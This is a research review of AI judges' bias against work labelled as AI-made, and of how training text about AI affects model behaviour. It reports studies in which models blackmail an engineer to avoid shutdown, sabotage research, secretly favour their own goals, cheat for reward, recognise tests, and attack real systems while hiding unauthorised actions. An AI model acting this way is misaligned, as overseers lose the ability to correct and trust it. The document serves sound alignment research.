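The gap with neutral labels is about a third smaller than the original, though the researchers describe the new gaps as comparable to it. The names and phrasing therefore probably produced part of the first result, and the bare distinction between human and AI produced most of it. When the researchers repeated the neutral-label test without randomness in the models' answers, the gap was 23.8 points. They did not test neutral labels on people, so the finding that models were 2.5 times as biased as people applies only to the original wording.

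A second study tested whether the effect depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote all 30 exercises and then judged one another's versions against Queneau's, making 17,596 judgements in total. They chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels, a bias of 25.8 points towards the human label. The bias ranged from −6.7 to +70 points across pairings of judge and writer, but every judge favoured the human label on average.

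One exercise leaves out the letter "e", which anyone can check by counting. Wright's translation keeps to the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it carried the human label, compared with 11 of 38 when it carried its own. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under its own (12 of 31). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the people checked the rule and many of the models did not. GPT-4o mini praised the faulty version for leaving out the letter.

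Haverals and Martin also compared the explanations a model gave for choosing between the same two texts when the labels were swapped. Across 5,846 pairs of explanations, the model switched its choice 32.5% of the time, and its reasons usually switched too. Claude Sonnet 4 cited Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a sign of imagination when the text had the human label, and as a distraction when it had the AI label. Arguments about whether a text followed a formal rule switched to favouring the other text in 30% of the pairs where both explanations used them, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity.

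The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not describe how they chose. A single explanation is a poor guide to a text's quality, since the same model may argue the opposite when the labels change. Some explanations also credited a text with features it did not have. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash praised a four-line poem labelled as human-written for following a haiku's syllable pattern more closely, although only Queneau's version followed it.

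### AI-use statements in scientific papers

Machine-learning conferences now require authors to disclose how they used AI. From 2027, every paper submitted to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, must include a section on it. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 of these submissions and replaced only the text of that section. They used six main statements:

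- No AI: the authors used no generative AI tools.
- Writing: AI checked grammar and polished the text.
- Code: AI wrote and edited the experimental code and helped edit the manuscript.
- Research help: AI gave feedback on the method, implemented parts of it and helped analyse the results.
- Research agent: AI planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, while the authors reviewed each step.
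- AI author: AI did everything, from the ideas to the text.

Six AI reviewers rated the papers in October and November 2026. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The overall rating ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Each language model was tested in two settings, rating directly in one and writing a full review first in the other. Two of the larger models were given only four of the statements, to save money. The experiment produced 23,652 reviews.

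When the statement said AI had helped with writing, code or research, no reviewer's average rating differed significantly from its rating of the same papers with the no-AI statement. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and the margins of error excluded an average loss of more than 0.21 points. The two statements that said AI did most of the work had larger effects, shown here as the change from the no-AI rating.

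| Reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after review | AI author, rating only | AI author, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | n/a | −2.42 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

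Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings to papers with an AI author. For the research agent, the drop was significant only for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Even Argon, which had the largest drop, kept the same rating for most papers. When it gave ratings directly, it lowered its ratings of 44 papers and raised its ratings of 8.

Even a loss of a fraction of a point may get a paper rejected. To estimate how often this happens, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer, matching ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. All papers began with the no-AI statement. The researchers then gave one accepted paper at a time the agent statement and checked whether its new rating was still high enough for acceptance. Because a second review can reject even an unchanged paper, they subtracted the share of papers rejected when the review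 was repeated without changes.

When the reviewers gave ratings directly, the agent statement raised Sonnet's rejection rate for its accepted papers by 18 percentage points, Argon's by 16 and Jev's by 13. After a written review, the increase fell to 10 points for Sonnet, which was no longer significant, and 8 for Argon. For the other three reviewers, the agent statement raised the rate by at most 4 points.

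The result also depends on whether a conference uses Jev's most likely rating or an average of all ratings weighted by its probabilities. The average takes 111 different values, so many papers sit just above the cut-off, and a small shift pushes most of them below it. For the same reviews, the rejection rate among the accepted papers rose by 77 percentage points with the average, compared with 13 with the most likely rating.

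The simulation may overstate the risk of disclosing AI use, because only one paper at a time did so. None of the 160 real statements the researchers read said that no AI was used, and 24 described work that an AI agent did largely on its own. If every author disclosed such work and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change.

### Disclosure and the author's race and gender

In *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people and models judged the same human-written news article. Half the versions included a note that AI tools had assisted with it. The researchers also varied the author's photo, name, pronouns and biography, so that the author appeared to be Asian, Black or white, and a man, a woman or non-binary. The article was rated by 1,970 people and by two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 2,520 ratings between them.

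Disclosing AI use lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the work by 0.11 points and Qwen's by 0.13 on a seven-point scale. Human raters' penalty was also below 0.15 points, so these models did not exaggerate it. The author's race and gender did not significantly affect the human penalty, much as Reif and her colleagues found for employees who use AI.

The models' ratings varied with the author's identity. When AI help was not disclosed, GPT-4o-mini rated articles by Black authors 0.14 points higher than those by Asian authors, and Qwen rated articles by women 0.13 points higher than those by men. These advantages largely disappeared when AI help was disclosed, so the favoured authors lost the most from disclosure.

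Cheong and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the models to favour groups that have historically faced discrimination, and that this preference is fragile. This fits the idea that developers targeted stereotypes about race and sex but not those about AI users. A simpler possibility is that the models were favouring relevant expertise. The article was about health, and to make the authors' identities memorable, the researchers added expertise related to those identities to the biographies, such as inclusive healthcare in Black communities. This would not explain why a line about AI removed the advantage, which is hard to determine from a single article.

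### Why the experiments do not show a decline

Haverals and Martin tested models from 2025 and earlier and found a large bias. Leysen and colleagues tested newer ones and found no detectable penalty for most kinds of AI use. The two experiments measured different things, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the bias has faded as models improved or as people grew used to AI.

The labels are the most important difference. "AI-generated" means that AI wrote the whole text, and its nearest equivalent in the paper experiment is the AI-author statement, which every reviewer penalised. The statements about help with writing or code are closer to the line in the news article, which lowered ratings by about 2% of the length of the scale. For some of the newer reviewers, the margins of error include a drop of about that size, so even this comparison does not establish that the penalty has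 gone.

The tasks also differ. The Queneau judges had to choose between two texts, so a slight preference could decide the choice when the texts were nearly equal. A reviewer who rates one paper on a coarse scale may have the same slight preference without changing the rating. Even for the same judge, the size of the effect can depend on the measure. In Sonnet's results, an average loss of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale came with an 18-point rise in rejections.

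No model was tested in both experiments, and the models in the Queneau study show no clear trend with age. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, had the largest bias in the first study. But GPT-4, which is almost as old, reversed its arguments least often in the second. It reversed arguments about vocabulary and spelling in 14% of its paired explanations, compared with 48% for Mistral Medium 3, which came out two years later. To find out whether the bias is declining, researchers would have to give successive generations of models the Queneau task with the same labels.

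### A stereotype or a reasonable concern?

A lower rating for AI work may be fair, because a stereotype can be accurate on average. If papers by AI agents contain more errors than other papers, a reviewer who cannot check the experiments has some reason to expect errors in the next one by an AI agent.

How much the label should count depends on how much of a paper's quality the judge can assess by reading it. Suppose that papers by agents deserved a rating one point lower on average, and that a careful reading revealed four-fifths of a paper's quality. The label would then justify lowering the rating by the remaining fifth of a point, or 0.2 points. The penalties for the agent statement range from nothing to about half a point, so some could be reasonable under assumptions like these. However, none of these experiments measured whether papers by AI agents are worse.

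This defence does not work for the experiment with Queneau's exercises. The judge had to decide which text better matched a style, and it had both texts in full. Knowing the author could not help it determine whether a passage contained the letter "e". The bias in that experiment is therefore the clearest case of a judgement about a category overriding the evidence.

Leysen and colleagues reject the defence for papers too. They argue that a reviewer who has doubts should examine the code and data rather than lower the rating without checking. They also point out that reviewers do not mark a paper down because a master's student collected the data. This is persuasive where the reviewer can get the code and data. A reviewer who has only the paper must either ignore the doubt or let it affect the rating, and people do sometimes trust a result less when they know a beginner produced it.

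Someone should have to answer for a paper that turns out to be wrong, so a penalty could also reflect a lack of accountability. In the agent statement, the authors said they had reviewed each step and took responsibility, so this is an unlikely reason for its penalty. But the AI-author statement was the only description of AI use without a line about responsibility. Its larger penalty could reflect doubts about quality, the lack of a responsible person, or an assumption that such a paper breaks the conference's rules. Testing the statement with and without that line would help separate these explanations.

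The effect of writing a review first also suggests that some of the penalty was not a considered estimate of quality. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.12 points off papers with an AI author when it rated them directly, but only 0.51 after it had written reviews of the same papers. For all five language models, the penalty for the agent statement was smaller after a review. A model that has just written about a paper's strengths and weaknesses can base its rating on more than the label. The Queneau judges had to name their choice before explaining it, which may be one reason the labels affected them so much.

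### Models prefer machine-written text when it has no label

The penalty seems odd because a well-known finding points the other way. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films from short descriptions. Each item had one description written by a person and one written by a model, and the prompt didn't state which was which. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the machine-written description.

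| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though for products it is probably too large to be due to chance. The human comparison matters because machine-written descriptions might be better. Yu (2025) raises this possibility in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter about the study, and notes that amateur writers may produce less polished text. Yu also argues that, without a label, the models may have been responding to style and not to the writer's identity.

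*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) supports the explanation from style. The five models tended to choose machine-written text, whichever model had produced it. Because the same models wrote and judged the descriptions, Żatuchin could check whether each one especially favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general habits and the text's general appeal would predict, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points.

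Hiring may be different. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), summarised by TRAILS in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, reports that models screening résumés could favour those they had written themselves over those written by people or competing models. Both results are still about unlabelled text.

One possible reason for the preference is familiarity, which researchers can measure as perplexity. If a model assigns the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words of a text as it reads them, the perplexity is

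(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity is lower when a model finds the words of a text more probable. If it gives every word a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because a similar model picked the words for being probable. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it.

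The preference is not universal. In the first Queneau study, models chose the unlabelled AI text almost exactly half the time. Leysen and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real peer review, in which AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers until the analysis accounted for the papers' quality.

### Familiar text and an unfamiliar group

The two kinds of result are compatible if a model's response to a text and its response to a label have different origins. In the 14-model study, models judging the same material chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels and 39.9% of the time with true labels. People showed the same pattern in the first study, dropping from 55.3% to 47.8%, so it is not unique to models.

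In the Queneau experiment, language models were less favourably disposed than people were towards work labelled as made with AI. A simple version of the contact hypothesis would not predict this. Language models have read a great deal of machine-written text and produce it themselves. If such exposure worked like contact with a group, it should make them better disposed towards work with the AI label, or at least no worse disposed than people are.

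Exposure to AI-written text may fail to reduce a model's bias against work labelled as made with AI, because the text rarely identifies its author. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 neutral product descriptions written by AI, of which 10 carry the label "AI-generated", and 90 human-written articles that use the same label, of which 54 are critical. The label then appears in 100 passages, and 54% of them are critical. The other 990 descriptions make the style familiar but don't change what the label is associated with. If all 1,000 had carried the label, only 54 of the 1,090 passages containing it, or 5%, would have been critical.

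Allport's tenants and sailors knew which group their neighbours and crewmates belonged to. A person who had unknowingly lived next door to members of a disliked group for years would have no reason to think better of the group. Much machine-written text likewise reaches models unlabelled, partly because many people who use AI do not say so. On this account, a model's response to the label comes mainly from what people write about AI. Haverals and Martin offer a similar explanation, that training text often pairs mentions of AI with criticism. They add that post-training, which rewards answers that people prefer, may teach models to defer to human work. Their experiments cannot test either idea because they did not vary the training.

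A training experiment could test whether exposure to machine-written text reduces bias more when the text is labelled. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same machine-written passages, identifying the author in only one copy's training text, and then repeat the label swap. If exposure can act as contact when the group is identified, the copy trained with author labels should have a smaller attribution bias. If the two copies have the same bias, familiarity with the text is probably irrelevant to the stereotype.

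The best hint so far comes from the paper experiment, in which Leysen and colleagues also tried versions of the agent statement that named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the agent. More writers have used ChatGPT than either of the others, so if writers' contact explained the penalties, ChatGPT's should be the mildest. Yet ChatGPT had the largest average penalty in six of the seven settings, counting Jev's most likely rating as one setting. Salience fits this result better, since ChatGPT is also the name that appears most often in public arguments about AI.

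The differences between the names were mostly about a tenth of a point, and the researchers compared each name only with the no-AI statement. The reviewers may also have treated a product best known as a chatbot as worse at running experiments. None of the reviewers came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the result could partly reflect a bias in Google's and Anthropic's models against a leading rival's product.

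## How training text about AI systems shapes a model's behaviour

Novels, films and research papers portrayed AI systems that deceive or overpower people long before anyone could talk to one. Language models learn from this text, and developers then train them to play the part of an AI assistant, so a stereotype about AI could affect how a model behaves. In the most direct test, small models chose harmful actions less often if their training text contained little discussion of AI, and far less often if it contained extra accounts of AIs behaving well. Later experiments with larger models and more realistic tests have had mixed results.

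### Public descriptions of AI since ChatGPT

If contact with AI changes how people write about it, their descriptions should have shifted once chatbots became common. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They ran the survey in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 usable answers. People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each) or a search engine (9%), while 57 people (0.5%) compared it to a thief.

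The researchers used language models to score the answers. An answer counted as human-like if "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" as the word for the AI. They scored warmth and competence by comparing the meaning of each answer with lists of words that earlier research had linked to the quality or its opposite. Over the period, the share of human-like answers rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those to computers and search engines rarer.

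The contact hypothesis predicts the rise in warmth, and the fall in competence is unsurprising if more people had seen chatbots make mistakes. But Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month, so they could not tell what caused the change. AI companies released several major models during the survey, and even people who had used AI all along might have described it more warmly if the new models were friendlier. The scoring was also rough, with "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both counted as warm descriptions. Random errors like these would normally hide a trend rather than create one, so the shift is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

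Frequent use of AI tools was the strongest predictor of trust in AI and of willingness to use it in future. This could be self-selection, as in surveys of contact between groups, because people who already trust AI may use it more. Researchers could test this better by giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users, then asking everyone for a metaphor for AI several weeks later. They should also ask about AI systems that the participants had not tried, because people who grow fond of one chatbot may keep their old opinion of AI in general, much as the Christian footballers in Mousa's study warmed to Muslim players but not to Muslims elsewhere.

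A change in public opinion would reach models slowly. Developers train models on text from many years, so new descriptions add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Novelists and journalists also write far more about AI than the average survey participant does. To learn whether any of this text affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models on different versions of it.

### Training on good and bad portrayals

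*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who develop or use it. Suppose a model that has only been pretrained has to continue a text that begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a chance to avoid being shut down. The continuation will depend partly on what AI systems in the training text did when they had such a chance. If they usually schemed, the model will tend to write an assistant that schemes too, and the expectation that AI systems scheme comes true once a developer lets that assistant act.

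Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. Each read about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The ordinary model read unfiltered web text.
- The filtered model read the same text without most of the discussion of AI. The filter also caught hostile mentions of other intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It removed about 9% of the text, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of the rest.
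- The bad-examples model read the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action.
- The good-examples model read the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI in the same kind of situation acts well.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

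The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the current model's own goals. The misaligned action usually offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or escape from shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, here called the main questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers held them out by producing no documents about them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

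| Model | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on the least text about AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model on both sets of questions. If a lack of training text about AI led to such choices, this model should have made the most. With little text about AIs to learn from, it may have imitated how people in responsible jobs behave.

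Good examples had a much larger effect than the filter, although they added only about a ninth as much text as the filter removed. When Tice and colleagues combined the two, the result was about the same as with good examples alone. The hostile text evidently did little harm once the model was also trained on the good examples.

The good-examples model may simply have learned the answers to the main questions, since for each one it had read an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The held-out questions are therefore better evidence of a general expectation about AI, and misaligned choices fell almost as much on them, by 34 percentage points compared with 36 on the main questions. But the held-out questions were still a similar kind of test, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets and both asked for a choice between two actions in situations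 drawn from writing about AI safety.

### Why bad examples had so little effect

Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, slightly less often than the good one, so its score doesn't show that it strongly expected AIs to behave badly. After training on thousands of documents about AIs making the wrong choice in each situation, the bad-examples model was about evenly split.

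This is hard to explain if models simply match the proportions in their training text. Suppose the ordinary text contains *N* passages in which an AI faces a choice like those in the test, and that the AI chooses badly in 45% of them. Adding *G* good examples lowers the share of bad choices to

0.45*N* / (*N* + *G*)

This equals 9% when *G* is 4*N*, or four good examples for every original passage. Adding the same number of bad examples instead should raise the share to (0.45 + 4)/5, or 89%, but the bad-examples model chose the misaligned action only 51% of the time.

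The added hostile portrayals probably made no difference because other parts of the training favoured the good action. For example, all the models had practised on ordinary multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining, which may have taught them to pick whichever answer looked more respectable. Most text about people also praises honesty and condemns betrayal. It is less likely that the ordinary text already contained too many hostile portrayals for a few more to matter, because those portrayals should then have outweighed the good examples too. The researchers added about as many good examples as hostile ones.

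Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Chance differences between runs could explain the six-point effect of the bad examples on the main questions, but are unlikely to explain the effect of the good examples.

### Portrayals compared with contact

Training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs resembles media-based contact more than firsthand contact, because the model never interacted with those AIs and the events described never took place. The experiment supports the idea that favourable portrayals can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether real interaction with AI would do the same.

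It also provides little evidence about the effect of writers' contact with AI. Language models wrote both the good and the bad examples, so the difference between them came from their content rather than their writers' contact with AI. The filter removed both articles by people who used AI every day and novels by people who had never seen it. To test the effect of writers' contact, researchers would have to train one model on descriptions of AI by experienced users and another on the same amount of text, on matched subjects, by people without that experience. If the contact hypothesis holds for models in this form, the first model should have more favourable expectations of AI.

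The good examples had by far the larger effect in the experiment, contrary to Barlow's finding that bad contact predicts people's prejudice more strongly than good contact does. As the calculation shows, this may reflect a general tendency towards the good action and have little to do with how models respond to portrayals of AI.

The test measures stereotypes only indirectly, by recording what a model chooses when the prompt casts it as an AI. In a model fresh from pretraining, these choices closely reflect its stereotypes about AI systems as a group, because the model is predicting how a character called an AI assistant will behave. Post-training weakens this connection by teaching the model to play one particular assistant. The model could then behave well in that role while still predicting that other AIs will lie, or marking down work labelled as theirs. A direct test would ask the model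 to predict what an unfamiliar AI would do in a given situation, then what a person in the same job would do.

### Effects after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the main questions again, instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the good-examples model 9%. Post-training therefore did not erase the effect of the good examples.

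Surprisingly, after post-training, the bad-examples model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, though more than the good-examples one, both with and without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can suppress bad behaviour more easily once a model has a clear representation of it. They point to earlier research in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. The explanation is plausible, but the safety examples in post-training were a poor match for the behaviour they supposedly suppressed, because they mostly concerned users asking for something harmful, such as help with dangerous activities, and seldom an AI that wants power.

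The timing of the examples also mattered. When the researchers added bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the models remained more misaligned after post-training. Good examples also worked well when added late. After post-training, models that had read good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that had read them only in a final billion tokens. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing model without training a new one. However, adding them lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

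Models that learn a narrow bad habit in later training, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent this.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

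Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the blackmail test let the model act on its own using tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They add that it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Ars Technica's report on the study, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), quotes Anthropic as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

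An experiment with names comes closest to testing for a stereotype. In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the model's behaviour as Claude more than its expectations of AIs in general. The experiment measured the model's actions, not its descriptions of AIs as a group, but the difference is what one would expect if the model kept an unfavourable view of AI while behaving well as Claude.

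To change these expectations, the researchers trained models on synthetic stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The stories did not mention blackmail or resemble the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. A small set of 14 million tokens reduced misaligned behaviour. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model is rewarded for answers that score well.

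The success of these stories doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without science fiction. Tice and colleagues came closer with their filter, but it removed factual articles as well as fiction. In the first story experiment, the comparison model was not trained on any extra text, rather than on the same amount of other fiction, so the result could partly reflect additional training on thoughtful prose of any kind.

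Another of Anthropic's remedies, which used no stories about AI, worked at least as well. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on only three million tokens of these conversations cut misaligned behaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. If training on advice to people can fix the problem, a better image of AI is not the only remedy, and an unfavourable image may not be the only cause.

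Training examples also worked much better when the AI in them explained its values. When Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Stories can include such reasons because a narrator can describe a character's thoughts. Part of the stories' benefit may therefore come from their moral reasoning rather than from the character being an AI. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories are necessary, and acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

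Models can also learn facts about a character without adopting its views. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered questions about Claude's views differently from questions about their own. A model trained on many favourable descriptions of Claude may learn that Claude is supposed to be honest without applying this to itself, let alone to other AI systems.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

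OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Midtraining is training on extra documents between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI midtrained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third copy without either set. It then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and related subjects, with no safety training.

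On the original questions, the copy that had read good documents did best and the one that had read bad documents did worst, as expected. But the gaps were smaller than before, and all three copies usually chose the good action. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The differences between the models largely disappeared in less similar tests. OpenAI ran seven tests of how the models answered in conversation, covering matters such as deception, harmful advice and blackmail. The copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad documents had similar scores on five of them. The copy trained on good documents behaved better on the blackmail test, while the other copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. All three models had about the same average scores on tasks that gave them opportunities to cheat or break rules secretly.

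In conversation, both copies did at least as well on all seven tests as the copy trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI misalignment, whatever the AI does in them, may make misalignment more salient to the model and so help it learn good behaviour later. This would also fit the unexpectedly good result for the bad-examples model after post-training. This kind of salience differs from a group's prominence in public discussion, where tone matters. OpenAI also notes that the documents may have taught the models to recognise tests, in which case they would score better without behaving better elsewhere.

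This result makes the choice of comparison in the Anthropic study more important. If documents about badly behaved AIs can improve a model's behaviour, an experiment that uses stories about well-behaved AIs needs a comparison model trained on stories about badly behaved ones. Otherwise, researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the favourable portrayal.

The effect may have been weaker at OpenAI because it used only about 340 million tokens of text. However, Tice and colleagues found large effects after adding about 500 million tokens at the end of training, though a bigger model may need more. The type of later training may matter more than the amount of text. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and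 code, so it did not further encourage the model to behave like the AIs in the stories.

### When later training points the other way

The documents a model is trained on can determine what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents setting out different principles. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this influence breaks down. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading ships to routes, so that the models would have no earlier associations with it. Some models were trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit.

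The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When they later presented cases where the two conflicted, the models usually acted like the dispatchers in their earlier training text. Models trained on text about dispatchers who followed the charter did the same 90% of the time, and those trained on text about dispatchers who put profit first chose profit 92% of the time.

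The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive, and repeated the training. Charter readers followed the charter only 13% of the time, and profit readers chose profit 46% of the time. The replacement examples, which totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, outweighed 190 million tokens of description. In conversation, however, the charter readers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

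A model's behaviour in a role can therefore reverse while its statements about agents in that role stay the same. A developer who asked these models about good dispatchers would not have learned of the reversal. The same may be true of AI stereotypes, so researchers cannot infer a model's beliefs about AI from how it behaves as an AI, or its behaviour from its stated beliefs.

Descriptions also had a limited effect on behaviour that later training did not cover. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that showed five of the charter's seven rules being followed. Earlier training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. This may help explain why Tice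 and colleagues had such success on their own questions, since all their documents showed an AI making a particular choice.

The dispatcher experiments cannot show how easily later training overrides expectations from science fiction, which appear in many forms throughout pretraining data. If a few examples are enough to override them, ordinary post-training should already have replaced most of them in the situations it covers. That is compatible with Anthropic's account of Claude 4, whose safety training had hardly any examples of an AI acting on its own.

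Anthropic has used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but its researchers do not consider the problem solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

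Some of these incidents may have had little to do with portrayals of AI. A model can learn to cheat because cheating earned rewards in training, regardless of how its training text portrays AIs. Kutasov and colleagues say that their stories and documents would not prevent this.

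## Text written by a group and text written about it

Until recently, people wrote everything there was to read about AI systems, which makes these systems an extreme case of a group known through other people's descriptions. Many human groups are also known this way to a lesser degree, and this affects how language models portray them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found that a model playing a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision often sounds more like an outsider's imitation than like the people themselves. The same was true of models playing White Americans, although nearly every American writer has met many White people. A model's portrayal of a group may therefore depend more on who uses the group's name in writing than on who has met its members.

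### Why a label favours outsiders' descriptions

Web text rarely records its author's race, gender or disabilities. If a blind woman reviews a restaurant, her review affects what a model learns about restaurants, but nothing in it connects her words with blindness. The phrase "blind person" appears mostly where blindness is the subject, and sighted people write many of those passages. When a researcher tells a model to speak as a blind person, the model therefore draws heavily on text about blind people, whoever wrote it.

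Suppose, for illustration, that members of a group write 30% of the passages that name it. Each passage presents life in the group either as a struggle or as ordinary. Members write about struggle in 20% of their passages, and outsiders in 80% of theirs. The share of all passages that present a struggle is then

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

The table adds two models that learned from these passages.

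| Source of the portrayal | Struggle | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 20% | 80% |
| Outsiders | 80% | 20% |
| Model that samples in proportion to the text | 62% | 38% |
| Model that always picks the likeliest portrayal | 100% | 0% |

The model that samples portrayals describes a struggle about three times as often as group members do. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal, meaning that the answers are closer to outsiders' views of a group than to its members' views of themselves. The model that picks the most likely portrayal also flattens the group, because every answer is the same.

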